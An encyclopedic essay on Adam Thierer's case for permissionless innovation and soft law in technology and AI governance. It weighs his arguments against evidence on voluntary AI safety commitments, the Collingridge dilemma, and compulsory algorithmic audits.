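# Adam Thierer on AI governance: soft law, permissionless innovation and opposition to AI safety regulation

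## Thierer's career and the case for permissionless innovation, 2010–2017

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that people should be free to build and release new technologies, including artificial intelligence, without government permission, and that existing law and informal rules can deal with most of the problems that result. He has worked on the politics of digital technology since 1991, mostly at think tanks that favour free markets. His earlier employers include the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, and he was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a smaller digital policy group. Eggerton reported in *Thierer Joins George Mason Mercatus Center* that the foundation ran out of money and closed. In 2010 Thierer moved to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia that promotes market-oriented ideas.

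Thierer stayed at the Mercatus Center for twelve years. His staff biographies there and at the R Street Institute, both titled *Adam Thierer*, give 2022 as the year he moved to R Street. R Street is a Washington think tank whose technology programme aims to encourage innovation and cut back regulation that it believes hinders speech, liberty and growth. By 2014, while still at Mercatus, he had worked out the rule he now defends at R Street.

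### Two defaults

Thierer set out the rule in a short book, *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), and enlarged it two years later. The second edition (Thierer, 2016) begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. People who answer yes follow the precautionary principle, which he defines as restricting or forbidding an innovation until its developers can prove that it will not harm any person, group, cultural norm or existing law. Under permissionless innovation, the opposite default, anyone may try out a new technology or business model unless somebody makes a "compelling case" that it will seriously harm society, and people deal with problems if they arise.

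Permissionless innovation moves the burden of proof from the developer to the critic. The precautionary principle would require a company to satisfy a regulator that its self-driving car is safe before driving it on public roads. Under permissionless innovation, the company can start driving, and a regulator who wants to stop it must justify doing so with a cost-benefit analysis. If the car hits someone, product liability law makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by defects, which gives it a reason to fix them.

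Thierer thinks permissionless innovation saves lives. When he wrote, more than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and driver error was the main cause of over 90 percent of crashes, so more people would die each year a safer car was delayed. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the new car being safer, which a regulator would want the company to demonstrate.

A fair amount of Thierer's case against precaution works only against a strict version of the precautionary principle, which requires proof that a product will do no harm. Nobody could prove that of an ordinary car, let alone a robotic one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Thierer quotes in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), describes a milder version, in which regulators should guard against potential harms even where the causal chain is unclear. A rule requiring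 crash data before sale would fit that description, and a competent company could meet it.

Thierer accepts precaution as an exception to permissionless innovation when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives private possession of uranium as an example. This exception depends on what counts as a harm, and in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) he admitted that neither side of the debate has a definition the other would accept.

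### Trial, error and unseen costs

The positive argument starts from the claim that people learn what a new tool is good for, and how it fails, by using it and making mistakes. Thierer takes this from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) attacked the hope of "trial without error". Wildavsky reasoned that someone who must know the outcome of every step beforehand will never take one, and that old hazards remain in the meantime, as when a ban on a risky new technology leaves a risky old one in place.

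Thierer also argues that the harm done by blocking a useful product is hard to see, because the people it would have helped never find out, whereas the victims of a harmful product can be identified. He borrows the distinction between the seen and the unseen from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economic writer, and his main example is the internet. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for commercial profit. The government kept commerce off the network until the early 1990s, probably with good intentions and without knowing what it was holding up. Browsers, online shops and search engines followed quickly after the government lifted the ban, and only then could people see what it had delayed.

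Thierer credits a series of deliberate choices in Washington. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left the internet largely outside the old broadcasting and telephone rules, and its Section 230 shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which recommended that the private sector lead. A year later Congress barred discriminatory taxes on the internet.

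The internet is good evidence for Thierer's claim that a restriction can prevent enormous benefits without anyone noticing. It doesn't show how often this happens, because he chose the case knowing how it ended. It is also not a pure case of government standing back, since public agencies ran the original network and Congress stepped in early with Section 230, a statute that changed the ordinary liability rules in the platforms' favour. For medicine, Thierer quotes an investor, Tim Chang, who says he will "scream in fear and run away" from any business plan that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The quote is decent evidence that drug and device review deters investment, but it leaves out the injuries that review prevents.

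The last step combines the other two. People can imagine a disaster for any new technology, so a government that lets worst cases guide it "at every turn" will block nearly all of them, including those with the best outcomes. This conditional claim is hard to dispute, and legal writers still use it. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law journal article, cites the 2014 book to support the view that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. But few governments let worst cases guide every decision. Even the FDA, Thierer's own example of a precautionary agency, approves drugs with known side effects.

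### Technopanic and threat inflation

A year before the book, Thierer (2013) explained why he thinks governments adopt precautionary policies anyway. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new medium or technology, especially to its use by young people. Threat inflation is the rhetoric that encourages such panics. Thierer takes that term from foreign policy studies, where it means an attempt by elites to raise more alarm than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

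Thierer breaks the typical appeal to fear into its parts. On cybersecurity, the argument is roughly that attacks will get more sophisticated until one is catastrophic, that we will be defenceless if we don't regulate digital networks soon, and that we should therefore regulate them comprehensively. The premises may lack evidence, and the conclusion ignores milder remedies. Such arguments can still win broad political support. In 2006 a bill to ban social networking sites from schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives, though it failed in the Senate. Thierer adds that constant alarm makes citizens suspicious, leads them to distrust the press and draws attention away from worse dangers.

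His best-known example is Gmail. In 2004 Google offered a gigabyte of free email storage, while the leading rival offered less than ten megabytes. Google paid for the service with advertisements that software matched to words in each message. Privacy groups campaigned to ban the practice. Policymakers did nothing, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people had accounts.

The numbers show only that people got used to it. Thierer writes that they adapted their privacy expectations, but that description fits a real loss of privacy about as well as a false alarm. Calling a threat "inflated" also requires a disinterested analysis first, and the label adds little to that analysis.

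### Hard law, soft law and the pacing problem

Thierer doubts that a government could keep up with technology even if it wanted to regulate early. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020), a law journal article on information and communications technology, he describes the pacing problem, which is the failure of law and regulation to keep up with technological change. He defines hard law as what governments adopt through formal procedures and can enforce, such as statutes, regulations and treaties. A formal repeal also counts as hard law. Soft law is a looser, constantly changing set of arrangements, such as agency guidance and industry standards, that steer behaviour but are less binding.

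The problem has causes on both the supply side and the demand side. On the supply side, chips, sensors, wireless networks and cloud computing get cheaper and better together, and progress in each speeds up the others. In a 2018 Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer cites the price of reading a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. On the demand side, people soon rely on a useful new tool and expect a better one next year, so officials find it very hard to take the tool away. Thierer adds a third cause, which is that government has accumulated so many old rules and patches that it can no longer adapt. These examples are much better evidence of the speed of technology than of the speed of law, though some regulators agree with him. Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration, joked in 2016 that government moves at "the speed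 of government".

### First applications to AI

Thierer applied permissionless innovation to robots and AI in September 2014, in a dispute with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opens with Toyota drivers' reports of sudden acceleration. The federal road safety agency lacked the expertise to check the cars' software and had to borrow engineers from NASA. States were struggling too. Nevada's first driverless car law, passed in 2011, defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that it covered cars already on sale, and legislators had to replace the definition.

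Calo wanted a small body of engineers and lawyers to fund research and advise agencies, legislatures and courts. It would not write rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation". He explicitly rejected a precautionary default. He singled out robots because they can touch people, they behave in useful ways their operators can't anticipate, and people respond to them as if they were social beings.

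In *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, Thierer (2014) argued from two principles: that governments should not regulate preemptively without a thorough benefit-cost analysis, and that they should not create agencies for particular technologies where liability law, contracts, education and social pressure are enough. The full essay, on the Technology Liberation Front blog, makes four main objections.

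- Agencies that start as advisers end up regulating.
- The companies under an agency tend to capture it. Thierer points to broadcasters and the Federal Communications Commission, and to the airlines, which ran a cartel with the help of the Civil Aeronautics Board until reformers in the Carter years moved to close the agency down.
- The United States came to lead in computing and the internet with no federal commission for either.
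- Robots run on the same chips, networks and software as everything else, so a robotics commission would soon be a computing commission.

Calo more or less concedes the first point, since he writes that he wants the kernel of an agency that could one day regulate "in earnest". He has the stronger argument on liability. Thierer expects courts to extend product liability to robots as they extended it to earlier machines. Calo worried that, because the law assigns blame by intent and foreseeability, victims of a machine whose behaviour nobody foresaw could have no one to hold responsible. Precedent offers some comfort but doesn't resolve that problem. Still, the two men were closer than the tone suggests. Calo had argued for shielding makers of open robotic systems from liability for what users do with them, which is more protection than Thierer was asking for.

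Thierer's first long treatment of AI grew out of a White House consultation. In 2016 he and Castillo submitted a comment urging patience, and the next year they and Russell published a fuller case, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017). The paper observed that the commenters who wanted the strictest rules worried less about jobs than about discrimination by algorithms. It objected to a White House proposal called "equal opportunity by design", under which engineers would build safeguards against discrimination into a system from the start and maintain them throughout its life. Thierer and his coauthors wrote that such a mandate could potentially give regulators control over every stage of writing and testing code, and so slow down the tools that might reduce inequality. Their objection depends heavily on that possibility. They proposed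 repeating the internet policy of the 1990s instead.

They also predicted that most AI would stay "weak" for the next few decades, meaning good at one narrow job. A trading program can't plan a route through traffic, for example, and Siri can't trade gold. The prediction failed in about five years, once companies released chatbots built on language models that handle many unrelated tasks. This supports their warning that people are bad at predicting AI, but it weakens their case for patience, which is easier to make if AI is expected to stay specialised for decades.

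### The Collingridge dilemma

The deepest objection to permissionless innovation predates Thierer's case for it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is too much a part of economic and social life to control easily. City officials could easily redirect driverless cars in their first year but wouldn't know what changes to ask for. Twenty years later they would know, but the city might already have rebuilt its streets around the cars.

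Permissionless innovation delays correction until problems are hard to fix. Thierer's test for precaution makes this worse because it requires harm to be immediate, so it rules out precaution against a slow-building harm while that harm is still easy to fix.

Thierer responded to the Collingridge dilemma in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), published by the Technology Liberation Front. He argues that the dilemma restates the pacing problem and adds a recommendation to control technologies while they are young. He complains that those who make this recommendation rarely say what the controls would be, though he lists exceptions, including a robotics commission. That is a fair criticism of these writers, but it would not refute the dilemma even if all of them were vague.

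The part of Thierer's reply that addresses the dilemma is what he calls soft determinism, the view that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure, so a society that acts late still has some power. He argues that people adjust, improve their tools and "muddle through", as they have before. That may be right, but his account of the pacing problem assumes the opposite, that officials can hardly take a technology away once the public is attached to it. He treats entrenchment as strong when arguing that regulation will fail and as weak when arguing that it can wait. Both could be true of different technologies, but the essay doesn't work through any cases of harms that people corrected after a technology was established, which would be needed, with some idea of how difficult or expensive the correction was, to tell which technologies fit which claim.

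According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's version, which concerns timing; other scholars have built versions around uncertainty. If uncertainty is the real problem, waiting may not produce the knowledge that trial and error promises. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) applies Thierer's favourite insult for his opponents, "technocrat", to permissionless innovation itself, which he treats as a barrier to democratic control of technology. That charge has some force in the case of driverless cars, because the pedestrians who share a street with a test vehicle never agreed to the trial.

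Thierer has never treated permissionless innovation as a call for no oversight. In a 2018 essay, a week before his reply to Collingridge, he wrote that policymakers would not give up overseeing new technologies, "nor should we want them to", and that soft law was the way to do it.

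## Soft law as a way to govern AI, 2018–2022

Later in 2018 Thierer and two colleagues, Hagemann and Skees, developed that remark into a 93-page law journal article, *Soft Law for Hard Problems*. The article argued that soft law was gradually replacing formal rulemaking for driverless cars, drones, internet-connected devices and advanced medical technology. In the United States, they wrote, soft law had already become the main way of governing new technology, and they expected the trend to continue "for better or worse". This thesis is mostly a forecast, so someone who dislikes soft law could accept it, and the three suggested ways to restrain soft law's worst risks.

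Soft law includes many tools. Agencies publish guidance, hold workshops and talk to companies informally. Some agencies run sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before full release. Trade associations write technical standards and codes of conduct, and private bodies certify products. Public education is the mildest tool. Hagemann, who summarised the article in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, calls the resulting documents "soft criteria". He thinks they get their legitimacy from the multistakeholder process, a negotiation in which companies, civil society, experts and often government agree on practices.

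### How a multistakeholder process works

Mobile app privacy is a typical case. In early 2012 the Obama administration asked Congress to pass a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and called for negotiated codes of conduct to put its principles into practice. Congress did not act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the Commerce Department, went ahead with the codes and convened the first meeting in July 2012. It chose the topic and kept the meetings open, while trade associations, advocacy groups and others negotiated the text. A year later they had a code on how apps should tell users what data they collect. Thierer uses a common saying, "government steers and industry rows", to describe this division of labour.

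Companies could ignore the code at little risk, but adopting it had legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it uses that power to hold companies to their public promises. A company that adopted the code and broke it could therefore end up with a consent decree, a settlement that imposes penalties.

Privacy groups walked out of the NTIA's facial recognition talks together in June 2015, after failing to get companies to agree to comprehensive limits on commercial use. The NTIA still published recommended practices the following year. The walkout shows a gap in Hagemann's case for such talks. He quotes the regulatory scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who wanted public interest groups to have the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. Thierer's accounts of the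 NTIA process describe a place in the talks but no right to sue, so an advocacy group that is losing the argument can do little except leave.

### The four case studies

Thierer's *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020) looks at how soft law arrangements turned out. It appeared in a journal issue that Arizona State University's College of Law describes as part of a project on soft law for AI, which looked to older technologies for lessons. According to the Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021), Thierer was one of four scholars invited to contribute, and his research involved dozens of interviews. He also drew on his own experience taking part in soft law negotiations.

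| Area | Who convened it | What they agreed | What bound anyone | Thierer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | NTIA, from 1998 | To hand the internet's naming system to ICANN, a private nonprofit, which took full control in 2016 | A government contract until 2016, then ICANN's monopoly over top-level names | Worked surprisingly well |
| Online content | Film, game and internet companies | Age ratings and content labels | Cinemas and console makers enforced ratings; nobody enforced web labels | Ratings fairly effective, web labels a failure |
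| Privacy | NTIA and FTC | A code for mobile apps (2013) and best practices for drones (2016) | FTC cases and consent decrees | In flux, with hard law getting closer |
| Cybersecurity | Security groups and several agencies | Shared best practices, including a 2014 federal framework | Insurers' conditions and fear of regulation | Likely to predominate unless a catastrophe prompts legislation |

The content case is the most instructive because the same idea succeeded in one place and failed in another. American film studios once enforced the Hays Code, strict moral rules meant to appease politicians and city censorship boards. In 1968 they replaced it with age ratings, which cinemas applied. In 1994, after parents had complained about violent video games and while lawmakers were proposing restrictions, the games industry set up a board to rate each title. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo then built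 consoles that could read the rating and let parents block the game. States that tried to restrict children's access by law eventually lost in the Supreme Court.

In 1999 Microsoft, AOL, British Telecom and others tried something similar for the web. Their Internet Content Rating Association asked websites to label their own pages so that browsers could screen them. Few sites did, so a parent's filter had to either allow all unlabelled pages, which defeated its purpose, or block them all, which shut off most of the web. The sponsors eventually gave up.

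Thierer's explanation is that the video game ratings board had a limited number of titles to rate and a few powerful companies willing to enforce the ratings. He calls it an "uncomfortable reality" that voluntary schemes may need this sort of private market power. In AI, a handful of companies train the most capable models and could enforce voluntary rules as the console makers did, but people can also download capable models and run them without any company's supervision.

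He also concludes that soft law works better for technical problems than for "amorphous" values such as safety and privacy, because people can't agree on what the words mean. This is a problem for governing AI with soft law, since much of the debate about AI is over safety, fairness and privacy. For AI, he particularly recommends public education, though he expects critics to call it toothless.

Thierer insists that people judge soft law against the alternative, which in many cases may be no governance at all. That test is fair, and the record of hard law sometimes supports his case. Congress passed an anti-spam statute in 2003 that did little to stop spam. But sometimes the realistic alternative is a state law. When Congress failed to pass a privacy law, California wrote its own, which took effect in 2020. Thierer also warns that a fight over hard law can crowd out soft law, and he thinks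 the net neutrality dispute did this to an expert group on managing broadband networks. His list of lessons omits the opposite risk, that a voluntary code will reduce the pressure on legislators to act.

### Applying soft law to AI

Driverless cars are Thierer's main AI example. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation hinted that it might certify such vehicles in advance and even approve changes to their software, but it soon backed off. Its next guidance came out in 2017 as version 2.0, numbered like software, and versions 3.0 and 4.0 followed by early 2020. In these documents, the department told companies what they "should consider" instead of what they must do.

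Hagemann credited the guidance with helping to avoid a patchwork of state and federal rules. Thierer (2022) was less confident in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote that state policies and industry practices had filled the gap left by Congress, and he asked how the federal guidance would affect the patchwork already forming. He also asked whether the informal approach would deliver both safety and innovation or undermine both, and whether regulators might suddenly change course. These are the right questions, but the case study has no crash figures that would help answer them.

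In January 2020 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked for comments on draft guidance about regulating AI. The draft told agencies to consider the effect on innovation before regulating, and offered three alternatives to regulation: sector-specific guidance, pilot programmes and voluntary standards. Thierer (2020), in *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance*, praised nearly all of it. His one substantial request was for a single database of guidance from the whole government, to make agencies more accountable. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments on it, but they can issue guidance much more casually, which leaves it open to abuse. An executive order of October 2019 already required each agency to list its own guidance online. But four agencies had separately issued advice that affected the security of driverless cars, and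 nobody could find it all in one place.

His book *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* came out the same year. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* summarises its sixth and seventh chapters, in which Thierer presents soft law as a way to reconcile permissionless innovation with "responsible innovation". Supporters of responsible innovation want developers to anticipate and address ethical problems before release. Under Thierer's compromise, developers can discuss safeguards with critics early on and build them in without waiting for permission.

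The Mercatus summary defends soft law against the criticism that it lacks enforcement power by arguing that it is better than precautionary rules that block useful products, and that without it there would often be no applicable law. The first argument favors soft law because it constrains developers less than a strict rule would, and the second because it constrains them more than having no law would. Either alternative may be the realistic one for a particular technology, but a defender of soft law has to say which.

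In the 2022 American Enterprise Institute report, Thierer conceded that critics who want hard law are correct "in many instances". He still called soft law the "second-best option", because Congress rarely passes technology bills and agencies rarely revise old rules. A 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never changed, though that figure does not show how many needed to.

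### What voluntary programmes have achieved

Thierer draws his evidence from selected cases. A team at Arizona State University tried to survey the whole field, and presented its data at a Carnegie Council (2021) event. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that Gary Marchant, a law professor whose work Thierer often cites, and his colleague Gutierrez examined more than 600 AI soft law programmes. The programmes came from around the world and many industries, and the team checked them against more than 100 criteria. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* reports that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver what they promised.

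A programme without such a mechanism may still work, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it does. The team still favours soft law, as the title suggests. It found that the more effective programmes had credible indirect enforcement and that people saw them as legitimate. The game ratings fit this finding well, since console makers enforced them.

The number of programmes is a problem in itself. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a separate dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards and describes the efforts as overlapping, fragmented and competing. Companies can evidently face a patchwork of standards even without state legislation.

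Soft law has a longer record in environmental policy. The symposium that published Thierer's case studies also included Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, which examines three voluntary schemes: the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, forest certification, and the LEED standards for energy-efficient buildings. It concludes that soft law has theoretical appeal but can be "quite limited in what it actually achieves". Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* notes that the 2018 article by Hagemann and his coauthors listed LEED among its examples of soft law's long history. Coglianese's conclusion is awkward for that article, because it suggests that a scheme can last for decades and become famous without solving much of the problem.

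The most direct evidence on AI comes from promises that companies made to the White House. In 2023 fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight commitments on safety testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

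All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing. They did much worse on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds.)

These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets a zero, even though most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. Other scores are too generous, since companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. But the White House set up no way to check, so the public has little other evidence.

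A second set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where twenty companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight had failed to do so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

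Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation is a harsh standard for such a young field. But a company that matched its peers' best score on every criterion would get 54 percent, so the low scores are not only the result of impossible demands. The companies' wording may matter more than their scores, since most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

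Some companies have also taken back promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also had a seven-person panel grade companies. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The changed pledges are stronger evidence than the grades because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

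Thierer values soft law because people can revise it quickly. But a company that can revise its own promise alone can also drop it just when keeping it becomes burdensome. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on accountability for this reason, and adds that when one company weakens its standards, its rivals have an incentive to follow.

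That paper also makes the kind of comparison Thierer asks for. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two. It rates the European Union's AI Act as strained on three and adequate on three. The FDA's oversight of medical AI, an example of the precautionary regulation Thierer dislikes, is rated adequate or strong on five. These ratings are the authors' judgments, not measured outcomes, and the FDA has a narrower job. Still, they count against the idea that hard law can't govern AI effectively.

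### Too weak or too coercive

Hagemann wrote that progressives had criticized soft law for not stopping companies from abusing self-regulation, while conservatives had criticized it for increasing the deference given to agencies.

Besides comparing soft law with no governance, Thierer answers the progressives by arguing that soft law is backed by hard law. If a voluntary code fails, regulators can still order recalls or bring deception cases, and injured people can sue. This is a good answer where the promise is specific. A company that says it will encrypt customer data and doesn't has deceived its customers. But a promise that a company "may consider" a pause is much harder to break, and suing after the fact is little help against the severe risks the Seoul frameworks are meant to prevent.

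Thierer takes the conservative complaint more seriously than one might expect, and his 2020 case studies supply some of the best evidence for it. The Federal Communications Commission used to send broadcasters letters asking about their programmes. It rarely revoked a licence, but losing one would have put a station out of business, so stations often changed what they aired. Insiders called this "regulation by raised eyebrow", and it helped the commission avoid First Amendment challenges. The FDA prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on its guidance for securing medical devices, but companies tend to follow it anyway to avoid trouble. Thierer asks, but does not answer, whether the FTC can fairly hold companies to best practices that never went through formal rulemaking.

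Some of his usual allies share the worry. In *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*, a response to an op-ed by his coauthor Huddleston Skees, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asks whether regulation of new technology can be voluntary and non-coercive.

Thierer's remedy is to publish all guidance and treat it as nonbinding. Publication would help a company learn what an agency wants, but it wouldn't remove the threat. The broadcasters already knew what the letters said, and they complied because the sender controlled their licences.

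Both complaints can be right, because they concern different agencies. Thierer observes that older agencies with broad powers steer companies more forcefully and expect them to follow "voluntary" advice. Soft law is therefore likely to be coercive where an agency can already withhold a licence or an approval, and weak elsewhere. The White House commitments were weak because they carried no penalty for breaking them.

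### Turning soft law into hard law

Thierer describes soft law as an "ongoing conversation" and doesn't expect it to end in a statute. Liu (2026) argues that it should end in one, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. Liu responds to a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of advanced AI models, and compares two earlier efforts that also appear in Thierer's case studies.

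The successful example is the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016 officials rewrote the annual audits of federal agencies' security to match it. A 2017 executive order required agencies to use it, and an accompanying memo gave them 90 days to report on their progress. Agencies that did poorly risked losing money for computer systems. The framework spread to contractors, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that followed recognised standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

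The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was the failure. In 2015, the Obama administration drafted legislation that would have let the FTC enforce its principles. Industry thought the draft was too strict, advocacy groups thought it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it.

Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government controls its own agencies' budgets and chooses its contractors, but it had no similar hold over Facebook's use of personal data. Liu thinks that because the government buys a lot of AI, it could repeat the cybersecurity approach by making voluntary standards a condition of federal business.

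This is a more practical route than waiting for Congress, but it wouldn't reach as far as Liu hopes. The 2017 order bound federal agencies, but the framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure. An AI company could decide that a federal contract isn't worth the conditions. Liu shows that organisations adopted the framework, but not that adopting it reduced breaches. As Liu points out, a president can also cancel an executive order with a signature, so a requirement that rests on one is only somewhat closer to hard law than the guidance it replaced.

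## Fairness mandates, compulsory audits and state AI laws, from 2022

While Thierer was defending voluntary codes, legislators had begun to write binding rules against bias in automated decisions. These fairness mandates usually cover decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. A company must check its system for discrimination, through an impact assessment before it is used or an algorithmic audit afterwards. Depending on the law, the company must then publish the results, report them to a regulator or fix any problems.

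New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the simplest audit mandates. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the city sets no pass mark, so an employer with a very low ratio can comply by publishing it.

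The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which Congress didn't pass, would have gone further by requiring larger companies to file impact assessments with the FTC and to try to "eliminate or mitigate" serious harms to consumers.

### Thierer's objections

Thierer supports algorithmic audits but objects to governments making them compulsory. In July 2022 he spoke at a Bipartisan Policy Center event and published an essay, *Algorithmic Auditing and AI Impact Assessments*. In his talking points, in the Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video on Algorithmic Auditing and AI Impact Assessments* (2022), he calls audits an important step towards making AI ethics a profession.

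One reason, he argues, is that no test gives the correct amount of privacy or safety in the way that an accountant can check whether the numbers in a ledger add up. Fairness poses a mathematical version of this problem. If two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect scoring system can't both give a score the same meaning in each group and make each kind of mistake equally often in both, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness the law means. New York chose the impact ratio, so this is a better argument against vague mandates than against all mandates.

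Chilson and Thierer (2022), in *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations*, added two technical objections. A machine-learning system learns from data, so certifying the algorithm without the data would not show how the system behaves. And developers release new versions weekly or even daily, so certification would delay improvements. Both objections are sound against approval before release, but much weaker against a yearly audit of a tool's actual results.

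The paper cites a European Commission estimate that the quality management system required by the EU's AI Act would cost a company roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up, plus $71,400 a year. Seven months later, Thierer (2023), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, gave the same figures as the cost of the act's mandates in general. Either the setup or the annual cost would be a burden for a small firm, but the figures are for a much more demanding law than New York's.

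Thierer also expects politicians to abuse audits. Whichever party holds power could define "safety" or "nondiscrimination" to suit itself and press developers to change their systems, much as the Federal Communications Commission once pressured broadcasters. His worry looks justified, since in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. But Trump acted through procurement, without an audit law, so keeping audits voluntary doesn't remove the danger of political pressure.

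### The analogy with environmental review

Thierer's most developed argument about cost compares AI impact assessments with those under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions. Thierer devoted an April 2023 essay, *NEPA for AI?*, to the comparison. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer 2023), R Street's Policy Study 283, set it out at length the same month.

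Early NEPA statements sometimes ran to fewer than ten pages. The average statement now runs to more than 600 pages and takes 4.5 years, and some have taken 17 years or longer. Small groups of opponents can use the process to block projects, including clean energy. Thierer expects compulsory AI audits to create the same "veto points" and bring AI development almost to a halt. He also expects many audits to be obsolete before they are finished and developers to move abroad.

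The averages come from the most extensive reviews. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* (2023) reports that 98 percent of substantive reviews concern projects with no significant environmental impact, which need only a shorter assessment. These assessments support Thierer's argument less than a 4.5-year average would, but they still support it because they now often run to hundreds of pages too. New York's transit authority waited two years for federal officials to decide which kind of review its congestion charge needed.

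A bigger problem for the analogy is that the legal mechanisms differ. NEPA delays a project because an agency has to finish its review before it acts. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made companies file assessments, but they would not have needed the FTC's approval to launch. NEPA projects can also be halted by lawsuits. The Institute for Energy Research, a critic of NEPA, describes the law as a purely procedural duty on federal agencies. It blames much of the burden on a 1977 order by President Carter, which led to court-enforceable regulations and so to more court orders halting projects. Outsiders could not seek such orders under an AI law that gives them no right to sue.

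The scholars Thierer cites wanted more than a copy of NEPA. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Moss and colleagues, identifies ten components common to existing kinds of impact assessment, such as public consultation and redress. It also warns that the impacts an assessment measures may miss the harm people actually suffer. The analogy holds up best for the growth in paperwork. A short disclosure can become a very long one over fifty years, and Thierer is right that people proposing new assessments should estimate that burden.

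### Voluntary audits and existing law

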